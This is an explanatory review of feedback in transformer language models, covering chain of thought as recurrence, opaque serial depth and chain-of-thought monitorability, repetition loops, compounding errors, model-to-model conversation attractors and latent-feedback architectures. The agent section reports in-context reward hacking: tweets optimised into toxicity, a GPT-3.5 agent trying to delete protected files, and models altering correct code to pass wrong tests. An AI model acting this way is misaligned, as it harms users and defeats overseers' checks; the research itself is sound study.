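Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) tested GPT-4 in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*. When it wrote out steps, its accuracy rose from 48% to 92% on parity, from 0% to 88% on reversing a list, and from 0% to 56% on multiplication. These results don't separate the effect of feedback from other effects of the prompt, and the failures without steps don't show that the architecture made success impossible.

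### Does this count as recurrence?

Researchers disagree about whether transformers are "recurrent" partly because they define the word differently. Tirosh and colleagues call transformers feed-forward, while Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that a model can use each written token as "a kind of recurrent state". Zhang and colleagues first distinguish strictly between recurrent processes, which compute the next state from the complete previous state, and autoregressive processes, which compute the next output from previous outputs, which may omit part of the state.

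They illustrate this with the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Someone who knows the last two numbers can continue the sequence, but someone who knows only whether each was greater than 1,000 has to start again from the beginning. Similarly, a chess program that passes on only its chosen move doesn't pass on the position of the pieces.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a chain of thought closes most of this gap. A language model can write a description of the chessboard, read it back and continue from there. They call this approximate recurrence and limit the claim to models whose tokens can express almost anything. A protein model that writes only amino acids couldn't describe its intermediate results this way.

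Later positions can read the stored keys and values of earlier ones, so much of the work remains available to higher layers. The claim that the model has to start from scratch at each token without such a description is therefore too strong. Each generated token also feeds into the lowest layer, whether or not it describes anything useful. A chain of thought adds content to this route and uses it more times, but the architecture is the same.

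For the shuffled cups, the argument for calling the process recurrent is strong, because one token contains the whole state of the task. Under the strict definition, the network is still not recurrent, because its full hidden state is never fed back into it. Calling the process recurrent would not make it cyclic, since a recurrent network also passes its state from one time step to the next, and its unrolled graph is acyclic too.

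### The only way down

Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as "the only way that information can flow down from later to earlier layers". This follows for a standard transformer because, in the table of arrows, only the arrow into a new token leads down. Every token the model generates can carry information this way, including those in its final answer. If the model writes a command and another program returns a result, the information still passes first through the tokens of the command.

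The claim still allows a lot of unwritten reasoning. Information can travel across thousands of positions without appearing in the text, as long as it passes through no more than L layers. The architecture also doesn't ensure that people can understand the tokens. Korbak and colleagues expect them to be readable by default because models learn from human language, but say further training could change this.

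Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified the limit on unwritten reasoning as opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of operations in the computation graph that passes through no point people can read, such as a token. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a fixed function, which takes two operations. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function, which takes four. The output multiplies and then adds four numbers in two rounds, which takes three.

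The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. It also limits the circuit's size, since otherwise an enormous lookup table would make any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical, so the published values are upper bounds.

| Model | Upper bound | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | by hand |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | by hand |
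| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | by hand |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | by hand |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 91 billion parameters | 4,096 | automatic |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | automatic |

If Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens, its total serial depth could be as much as 4.5 million operations, but its opaque serial depth is still at most 4,490.

The rows are not fully comparable. On the Gemma 3 models, the automatic method gives values about 28% higher than the calculations by hand. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated its depth for a text of 512 tokens, while they used the maximum text length for the Gemma 3 models. These differences may account for some of the result that they take as a sign that the mixture-of-experts design reduces depth. The value for Gemma 4, from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), is above Sheffield and colleagues'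 maximum of 17,000, but Sheffield and colleagues use more permissive rules for counting operations, which produce lower values.

A bigger uncertainty is which points people can read. DiffusionGemma writes by revising a whole block over several rounds. If its intermediate text counts as readable, the bound is 23,571, which is 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. If it doesn't, the depth is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

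Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that developers can apply before training to decide which tokens count as readable. Tokens qualify if the model first learned them from human material, the developer has added no new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. A chain of thought still counts as readable if later training garbles it. The measure therefore shows how much serial work a model could do between tokens, but not whether the tokens explain that work.

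Companies rarely publish the depth of their largest models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current models' computation graphs, including GPT-6 Astra's, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is nevertheless much harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. They consider the cause unclear, though greater depth may have contributed.

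## What the feedback does to generated text

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that produces the next state. For a model that is writing, the state can be the text so far, s(t), and the rule is

s(t+1) = s(t) followed by choose(p(t), u(t)),

where choose(p(t), u(t)) is again the draw of the next token, from probabilities that depend on s(t).

Feedback can make a small change in the state grow or shrink. Suppose a text is slightly more enthusiastic than usual, by an amount d(n) at step n, and each step changes that amount in proportion to its size:

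d(n+1) = d(n) + k d(n).

With k = 0.2 the feedback is positive, and an excess of 1 grows to about 237 in 30 steps. With k = −0.1 it is negative, and the same excess shrinks to 0.04. Text can't become 237 times as enthusiastic, so the growth has to level off, often at an attractor, which is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays in. An attractor can be a single fixed point or a cycle.

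People say a model is stuck in a loop when part of its state repeats, such as the last 30 tokens. The whole text never returns to an earlier state, because every step makes it longer. A program that always chose the most probable next token based only on the last 1,000 would have finitely many states, so it would eventually have to cycle unless it stopped. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, so having finitely many states doesn't explain why real models start repeating themselves so soon.

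### Repetition loops

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the dull, repetitive text that language models produce when the program strongly favours probable tokens. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem, but it returned in reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They took 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. (Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At 0, the program always takes the most probable token.) They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 units of text occurred at least 20 times.

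Every model looped at low temperatures. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned from the reasoning of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, while its teacher looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause, and they built a small task to show how. A start point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, a walker at the junction takes the right path with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but picking the right path is hard. A model that can't tell the paths apart splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each path 0.14, so going back, at 0.3, becomes the most probable move.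 At temperature 0, the walker returns to the start every time. A transformer with about 85 million parameters behaved much like this and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

This loop does not need positive feedback. The probability of going back stayed roughly constant however often the model had already gone back.

In real reasoning models, however, the probability of repeating looks fairly normal at the start of a loop and then grows with each repetition. Xu and colleagues, among others, had observed this in earlier language models by 2022.

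A loop lasts much longer if the model becomes more confident with each repeat. If a model always has a 50% chance of repeating its last sentence, the chance of 20 repeats in a row is about one in a million. If the chance is instead 50% after one copy, 75% after two and 87.5% after three, with the chance of escape halving each time, the chance of 20 repeats is 29%, and a model that gets through the first few will probably never stop.

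Pipis and colleagues produced this effect by making one training example in 1,000 a walk that goes back and forth between the start and the junction forever. In the trained model, the probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. An ideal predictor would do the same. An ordinary walker makes the round trip from the junction to the start and back with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the endless walker always makes it, so each round trip multiplies the odds that the walk is endless by about 4.8. Five round trips raise the odds roughly 2,450-fold, from about 1 in 1,000 to more than 2 to 1. The repeated text therefore acts as evidence that more repetition is coming, even though the model generated it.

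Whether a text is a trap also depends on the model that continues it. On one of the contest problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated a single statement forever at temperature 0. Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text up to the start of that loop, and it continued at the same temperature without getting stuck.

Raising the temperature gets a model out of most loops, but it does not correct what the model has learned. In a version of the junction task whose training walks sometimes included wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6.

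### Errors that lead to more errors

A model that has made a false claim can also go on to make further false claims that fit it. Muru Zhang and colleagues described this in 2023 as "snowballing" hallucinations.

A later experiment measured whether a model's past errors cause new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

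Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes become more frequent because of earlier mistakes or only because the text gets longer. They intervened on the tokens of the earlier turns, replacing the model's answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The scoring checked only whether the model had added the latest number correctly, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake.

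Larger models were less affected by length. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but inserted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt, since a history full of wrong sums is also a set of examples.

The experiment is good evidence that errors spread, but it doesn't show a model defending a false claim, because the wrong totals came without any argument.

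Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models pursue the right answer more than the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have ignored the earlier answers, since their reasoning did not refer back to them and the program removed the reasoning from previous turns. Removing earlier turns from the history also helped models that did not reason, which suggests that cutting off the feedback explains at least part of the improvement. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

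How easily errors arise also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3 models of the same sizes kept a counter that goes up by one at every step, and presents the result as consistent with the running totals. The models kept the counter correctly where they had failed to keep the running total, because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it.

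### Must errors compound?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" that token-by-token generation is bound to fail on long texts. If each token has an independent chance e of being an error, the chance of no error in n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With e = 0.001, this chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

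Sinha and colleagues apply the same formula to the steps of a task. They note that it assumes the error rate is constant and independent of what came before, and that the model never corrects itself. They also point out that the formula implies small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, while one with a 0.1% error rate has the same chance of completing about 693.

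Now suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a chance r of repairing the error at each token. The chance that the text is on the right track after n tokens becomes

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0 this is the old formula. With any larger r (and small e), the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving the first. For r = 0.05 the first term is 98%, however long the text. The model will almost certainly have made errors, but few of them will still be affecting its work at any one time.

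That result holds only if every error can be repaired. If one error in ten is permanent, the chance of avoiding a permanent error is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which again falls exponentially as n grows.

| Tokens | Right so far, no repair | On track, 5% chance of repair per token | No permanent error, if one error in ten is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 98% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 98% | 37% |

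A model that repairs nine in ten of its errors can write texts ten times as long with the same chance of leaving no error unrepaired, but that chance still declines exponentially with length. The model can usually correct a wrong line of algebra in a chain of thought, but it may be unable to undo an action such as sending an email. Assuming that errors are independent can also overestimate the model's reliability, since Sinha and colleagues found that errors make further errors more likely.

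The argument is valid, but it can't tell us much about a particular model until someone measures that model's rates of error and repair. Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176. If GPT-5 corrected none of its errors, it would need an error rate of about one in 9,750 steps to do this. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5 made so few errors or corrected some of them, and a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel. To estimate the rate of repair, researchers have to insert an error and generate the continuation many times, as in the resampling tests used in interpretability research.

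### Backtracking

Reasoning models often go back over a step or abandon an approach. This is negative feedback if an error in the text makes a correction more likely. Ordinary training on human text gives a model little practice at this, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Ranzato and colleagues with the idea of using reinforcement learning to provide that practice.

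A model can notice an error and still repeat it. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, but then made the same mistake. It repeated this whole sequence several times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a second version of the junction task, in which the walker tries one of the five paths at random and, if it is wrong, goes back to the start and tries again. An attempt takes six nodes and the average walk needs five attempts, so walks should average about 30 nodes. At temperature 1 the trained model's walks averaged 29.56. At temperature 0 the model turned back from wrong endings but kept choosing the same few paths, and it reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures.

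The model's preferences at the junction were partly there before it took any path, so reinforcement from its own earlier choices can't fully explain them. Its second choice also stayed the same on 60.29% of consecutive visits, even though the model never took that path at temperature 0.

Pipis and colleagues solved the problem with a small change to the training examples. They lowered by 0.1 the probability of each path the walker had already tried and gave the difference to the untried ones. The trained model then never repeated a path at temperature 0 and always reached the goal. The record of a past attempt now made the model less likely to repeat it, which is negative feedback through the text.

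### Paraphrases that alternate

A program can also feed a model only its latest output, replacing the text each time instead of extending it. The text can then return exactly to an earlier version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example with GPT-4o-mini, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

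Wang and colleagues measured two-step repetition as one minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so 1 means a perfect repeat. For English sentences, scores included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A high score alone doesn't prove a two-step cycle, because a model that stopped changing the text would also score 1. Neighbouring versions differed more than versions two rounds apart, which is better evidence of a cycle.

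The task helps explain the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, which discourages a fixed point, and the previous version is always an acceptable paraphrase of the current one. The shortest available cycle is then two steps. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the pattern to tasks that can be undone, and found high scores for polishing (0.86) and for translating back and forth (0.87). Translating back and forth alternates between languages by design, so its score reflects the wording settling down within each language.

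The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. The models' preferred wordings must therefore overlap. The procedure also favoured convergence because it kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round.

### Conversations between models

Two copies of a model can take turns replying to each other, so that each reply becomes input for the next. Anthropic ran such conversations for the 2025 system card (a report published with a new model) on its model Claude Opus 4. The prompts were open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom".

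In 90–100% of the conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The researcher who set up the experiments recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that the conversations differed in flavour but basically all followed this course.

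A common explanation, from the blogger Scott Alexander among others, is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did. A bias too small to notice in one reply could then dominate after 30, as in the example with k = 0.2. This fits the gradual build-up in the transcripts, but the transcripts alone can't establish it.

Varying the starting point tests an attractor better than repeating the same one. Anthropic's automated safety tests gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful. About 13% of those interactions also reached the bliss state within 50 turns, so the state's basin extends well beyond open-ended chat.

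The result also depends on whether the copies could end the conversation. When they could, they usually did so after about seven turns, before any of the spiritual material appeared. The experiment therefore partly measured what a model writes when it has nothing left to discuss and can't stop.

Newer models end up elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page that summarises later tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these most common endings for 30-turn conversations:

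| Model | Ending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | single emoji | about 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | circular discussion of being unable to finish | 55% |

According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, the bliss state accounted for 32% of endings in Opus 4.1 and disappeared starting with the 4.5 models. This attractor therefore comes from a particular model's training, not from token feedback alone.

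Conversations between models from other companies also have characteristic endings. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies began in a region common to all models and moved towards one typical of that model. This also happened when the models weren't assigned sides, and in repeated runs.

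Ko and Geiping's main score for how separate these regions are is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own replies. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, and all their values lie between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score cannot fall below 1, even for two identical groups. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

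When different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku changed little and pulled its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A conversation's course therefore can't be predicted from one model alone.

### Loops through tools and the world

An agent is a model that a program connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Its output changes something outside the text, and the result comes back as new input, so the full state includes the environment as well as the text. Starting a new conversation clears the text but doesn't restore a file the agent deleted.

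Pan and colleagues described a risk of this arrangement in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. A model tries to improve a measure of success over repeated attempts and causes harm that the measure leaves out. They had GPT-4 revise tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. A GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task. The weights stay fixed, so all of the optimisation happens through the feedback.

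Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the tweet task with four models and recorded how often toxicity tended to rise over successive versions.

| Model | Runs with rising toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% |

If toxicity went up and down at random, about half the runs would show a rise, so the result for GPT-3.5 is weak, although a test on the size of the trends still found an increase. The results for the other three models are clearer. GPT-3.5 supplied the engagement scores for the GPT-4 agent, so the audience in at least that loop was simulated, and real readers might respond differently. All four models are also well behind those in use in 2026.

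Instructions can weaken the effect. Wan and colleagues had the model list safety constraints before starting and then choose among several candidate tweets, which reduced the share for GPT-4 to 36.7%. A simple prompt that put safety first did better with GPT-3.5 (42.1% against 46.2%) and with Qwen2.5-72B (35.0% against 42.9%), contrary to their claim that their method beat every alternative.

Feedback from the environment can correct errors as well as cause them. A programming agent can run its code, see which tests fail and fix the code. But when *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results, even recent models often changed correct programs to satisfy them.

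## Passing hidden states from one token to the next

When a standard transformer writes "dog" after "a", the top layer's result at "a" reaches the bottom layers at the next position only through the choice of "dog". Some newer architectures add latent feedback, which sends hidden states from higher layers at one position to lower layers at a later one. The lower layers can then use results that don't appear in the text.

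### The added arrow

In the simplest version, the top state at position 3 becomes part of the input at position 4:

h(3, L) → h(4, 0).

The chosen token is still an input at the bottom layer, so h(4, 0) now has two causes. Other designs pass the hidden state from some layer s at one position to a lower layer ℓ at the next.

Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, point out that sending a state back to a lower layer at the same position would create a circular dependency, which a model could handle only by running its layers several times. Sending the state to the next position avoids this. Every arrow still leads to a later position or to a higher layer at the same position, so the graph is acyclic for the same reason an ordinary rollout is. However, the left-to-right mask is now essential. Without it, h(4, 0) would influence h(3, 1) and therefore h(3, L), which feeds into h(4, 0), creating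 a directed cycle.

If an arrow runs from layer s to layer ℓ at every position, the longest path through n tokens has

L + (n − 1)(s − ℓ)

layer steps, not counting the feedback steps themselves. Each move to the next position lets the path climb from ℓ to s once more. With feedback from top to bottom this comes to n × L, a length that a standard transformer can reach only by writing n tokens. Here the model could do it while reading.

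Opaque serial depth therefore grows with the length of the text, and the chain of thought is no longer the only way down.

Unlike token feedback, this route still works when the text is supplied rather than generated by the model. If a researcher changes the top layer's hidden state at "a" while the model reads "Fido is a dog", the hidden states at "dog" can change even in the lowest layers, although the word stays the same.

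### What to send, and where

The variant that Fan and colleagues tested on robot walks and short programs is called the Feedback Transformer. It averages the hidden states from all layers at a position into one memory vector,

m(t) = Σ w(ℓ) h(t, ℓ),

with learned weights w(ℓ) that add up to one. Every layer at later positions attends to these vectors, so layer 1 at "dog" can read a mixture that includes the top layer's result at "Fido".

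Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes a single hidden state from one position to the next instead of written reasoning. In Tang and Lu's description, the model gets extra positions between a question and its answer, and its top hidden state is fed back in as the input at these positions. A hidden state can keep several options open, while writing a word commits the model to one. Tirosh and colleagues cite a result that a two-layer transformer can find routes through a graph in only as many steps as the graph's diameter (the greatest distance between any two of its points) if its hidden states hold many routes at once. Following one route at a time takes quadratically more steps.

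In their own design, the Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT), Tirosh and colleagues send the model's probabilities to the next position along with the chosen token. The program keeps the 1,024 most probable tokens and averages their vectors, weighted by slightly flattened probabilities. A small added network combines this average with the chosen token's vector. If the model picks "dog" but also gives "good" some probability, the next position receives "dog" and a blend that contains some "good". This restores much of the information lost by choosing a single token.

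Turbo Connection links many layers to many layers. For a link from layer s to layer ℓ, Tang and Lu add one term to the usual update:

h(t, ℓ) = usual result + α D h(t−1, s),

where D is a learned matrix for that link and α sets its strength. Their models have 15 to 45 links. The matrices can start at zero, which means that an existing model behaves exactly as before until training changes them.

Attention Latent Feedback, from Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), lets the model learn which layers to read. It treats the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer as separate sublayers. The input to sublayer l at position t becomes

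(1 − ρ) × usual input + ρ × Σ β(i) M(i) v(t−1, i), summed over sublayers i ≥ l,

where v(t−1, i) is the output of sublayer i at the previous position and M(i) is a learned matrix. (On standard transformers, a further factor brings the two parts to the same scale.) The weights β(i) add up to one and depend on the content of those outputs. The share ρ starts at 1%, and training can raise it. The previous top state also enters at the bottom, next to the token.

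The best state to pass on may come from just below the top layer. When Xiong and colleagues sent a single state to the input and varied its source layer, a state from one or two blocks below the top worked slightly better than the top one. They suggest that the final state specialises in predicting the next token, which the next position already receives as input. When sublayers could read from any depth, they mostly read from nearby depths, and a version that averaged the nearest four kept 89–94% of the gain. In a small test, Fan and colleagues found that a memory made from the top layer alone worked nearly as well as one that mixed all layers, while one made from the first layer alone did no better than a standard transformer.

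Tang and Lu argue that the number of links matters, because feeding back one averaged vector helped a 1-billion-parameter Llama model much less than Turbo Connection did. But they fixed the strength of that vector at 0.1 and gave it no learned matrix, so the two methods differ in more than the number of links. LIFT also feeds back one averaged vector, which it passes through a trained network, and it improves on its baselines.

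In *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026), each layer's keys and values come from the hidden states leaving that layer, rather than from those entering it as in a standard transformer. Layer 5 at "dog" therefore uses the output of layer 5 at the earlier token "Fido", but no layer receives states from a higher one. With L layers and n tokens, the longest path has L + n − 1 layer steps. For 96 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 1,095 steps, compared with 96,000 when the top layer feeds back to the bottom.

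A position also attends to itself, which here would create a cycle, because the layer's output would depend on a key and value computed from that same output. Oncescu and colleagues therefore compute a temporary key and value from the layer's input. The current position uses this pair once, and later positions use only the final pair, computed from the layer's output.

### The price of waiting

Latent feedback adds little time to text generation, because the program already finishes each position before it starts the next. But it slows training. When the top layer at one position feeds into the bottom layer at the next, position 2 cannot start until position 1 has finished, so the program can no longer process all the positions of a training text in parallel.

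Fan and colleagues' Feedback Transformer took 3.5 days to train on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while a standard Transformer took 1.2 days. The Feedback Transformer generated text faster, at 2,176 words per second compared with 592 for the standard one, mostly because all its layers share one set of keys and values. In a reinforcement learning task where the inputs arrived one at a time, both designs trained at the same speed.

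One way to shorten training is to wait for earlier states less often. The model in *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) processes 512 tokens in parallel and then updates 512 state vectors, which the next block reads. A training segment of 4,096 tokens needs 8 of these steps. The states return to the same layer in the next block, so this is recurrence along the text without a downward arrow. Only one of the 12 layers is recurrent, and this adds about as much computation as a 13th ordinary layer would. Training can fail if the model learns to ignore the states, because it never recovers. Hutchins and colleagues prevent this with starting values that favour remembering.

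Tang and Lu similarly let a state skip ahead g positions, so the program can process tokens in groups of g. This shortens the longest path by about a factor of g. On a parity task with a 1-billion-parameter model, each training step took 4.87 times as long as normal with groups of 4, but only 1.36 times as long with groups of 16. The larger groups were harder to train. The model still reached 98.85% accuracy with weak links, but only 51.40%, close to guessing, with strong links.

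The Recurrent Transformer keeps every dependency but changes the order of the computation. The queries in a layer depend only on the layer's input, so all of them are available from the start. Once the keys and values for positions 1 to 4 exist, the program can add their contributions to the attention sums for positions 5 to 8 together, rather than loading them again for each position. For n tokens, this reduces memory traffic from order n² to order n log n. The feed-forward part must still run one position at a time, so Oncescu and colleagues process 512 texts in parallel to keep the hardware busy. They note that the method would fail if upper layers fed into lower ones, because the later queries would not exist yet.

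Attention Latent Feedback uses an approximation that does work with downward arrows. A first pass runs the plain transformer over the whole text. In a second pass, every position reads the states that the first pass computed at the previous position, so all positions can again run in parallel. After k passes, the first k tokens have exactly the states that sequential processing would give, and the later tokens have approximate states. Xiong and colleagues use two passes, only in the last quarter of training, which raises total training compute by about 25%.

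LIFT avoids the wait by getting the fed-back states from another model. This teacher, an ordinary pretrained language model, processes the training text and supplies its probabilities at every position. During training, the latent inputs therefore come from outside the model, as the tokens do, so no position has to wait for another. Tirosh and colleagues chose probabilities partly because two models with the same vocabulary can share them, whereas the numbers in one model's hidden states have no fixed meaning in another's.

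During generation the model has no teacher and must use its own probabilities, which may differ from those it trained on. To narrow this gap, Tirosh and colleagues train the model to match the teacher's probabilities as well as to predict the text. In the last 10% of training, they drop the teacher and use states that the model produces in one or two extra parallel passes.

Coconut has no such shortcut. Tirosh and colleagues class it among methods that are hard to scale because training has to generate the hidden states one after another. Tang and Lu say it also needs a training schedule based on existing written reasoning.

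### Gains at equal data and at equal compute

Researchers usually compare these designs by held-out loss. This is the average of −log p over texts kept out of training, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Reducing the loss by 0.024 nats raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.4%. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss.

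| Design | Parameters | Reduction in loss at equal data | Reduction at equal training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Transformer | 126 million | 0.084 | no comparison |
| Recurrent Transformer | 300 million | 0.032 | no comparison |
| LIFT | 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Attention Latent Feedback | 4 billion, of which 162 million are active per token | 0.022 | about zero |

The rows differ in their texts and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. All the models are small by 2026 standards, including the last, which uses only a small part of its network for any one token.

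The Recurrent Transformer's figure compares its best model with the best standard one. Oncescu and colleagues also report a gain of 0.057, but over a six-layer standard transformer, the weakest of the three they trained. The models they compared had the same number of parameters but not the same training time. On the multiple-choice tests, most accuracies were too close to chance to be useful.

Tirosh and colleagues give the most direct comparison at equal compute. Their 1-billion-parameter LIFT reached a perplexity of 18.81. A standard transformer reached 19.79 with the same data and 19.17 with about 40% more data, which matched LIFT's compute. The compute count includes running LIFT's teacher but not training it, and the teacher had trained on twice as much text as LIFT. LIFT therefore has an advantage when a suitable teacher is already available, but that advantage is doubtful if the teacher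 has to be trained first.

A simpler use of the teacher explains part of the gain. A standard transformer without feedback, trained on the same data to match the teacher's probabilities, reached 19.40. It also did slightly better than LIFT on arithmetic at this size, though LIFT did better at the two smaller sizes. Tirosh and colleagues trained each of the larger models only once, so small differences may be noise.

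They also compared designs with 135 million parameters at equal compute, averaging over three training runs.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 18.02 |
| LIFT | 18.04 |
| Feedback trained with a few parallel passes | 18.58 |
| T²MLR, trained with 16 parallel passes | 19.92 |

Here LIFT only matched the standard transformer on perplexity, although it was better at arithmetic. Both multi-pass designs did worse, because the extra passes left less compute for processing new text. The third row shows results for Tirosh and colleagues' own reconstruction of a design whose official code was not yet available, which may put that design at a disadvantage.

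Xiong and colleagues' results are similar. Attention Latent Feedback lowered held-out loss by 0.022–0.024 nats in three models of 1.6 to 4 billion parameters, compared with standard models trained on the same data. In the largest, average accuracy on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. Generating a token with feedback takes about 1.1% more compute, plus extra memory traffic. A standard model of the same size would need 1.38 times as much text, or about 10% more compute, to match the loss of the smallest feedback model. But Xiong and colleagues find that a larger standard model does about as well if the extra compute is spent on it instead. Feedback is most useful when data are scarce or the model must stay small enough to run cheaply.

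Hutchins and colleagues tested their block-recurrent models more fairly than most, by comparing them with a 13-layer model that used the same amount of compute. One version was slightly better at predicting old books byte by byte, at 0.985 bits per byte against 0.989, but its training steps were about 6% slower.

Tang and Lu tested the largest dense models, but they adapted existing ones instead of training from scratch. The models had to answer without writing steps. Each arrow below goes from the standard model's accuracy to the same model's accuracy with Turbo Connection.

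| Model | Parity | Arithmetic | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 92.9% → 100% | 38.2% → 42.7% | 7.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.8% → 100% | 36.1% → 45.8% | 15.9% → 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 100% | 48.3% → 51.9% | 23.9% → 24.8% |

Both versions had about the same number of trainable parameters and the same training limits, but on the 1-billion-parameter model each step with Turbo Connection took more than four times as long. Tang and Lu don't report how the standard models would have done with that extra time. The standard models also had enough depth to compute parity, since a single layer can do it by counting and the strings had at most 70 digits. The parity scores are therefore weaker evidence about architecture than they appear, and feedback seems to have made a good method easier to learn. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter model with Turbo Connection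 trained on strings of up to 10 digits and stayed perfect on strings of up to 30.

### How much of the extra depth do models use?

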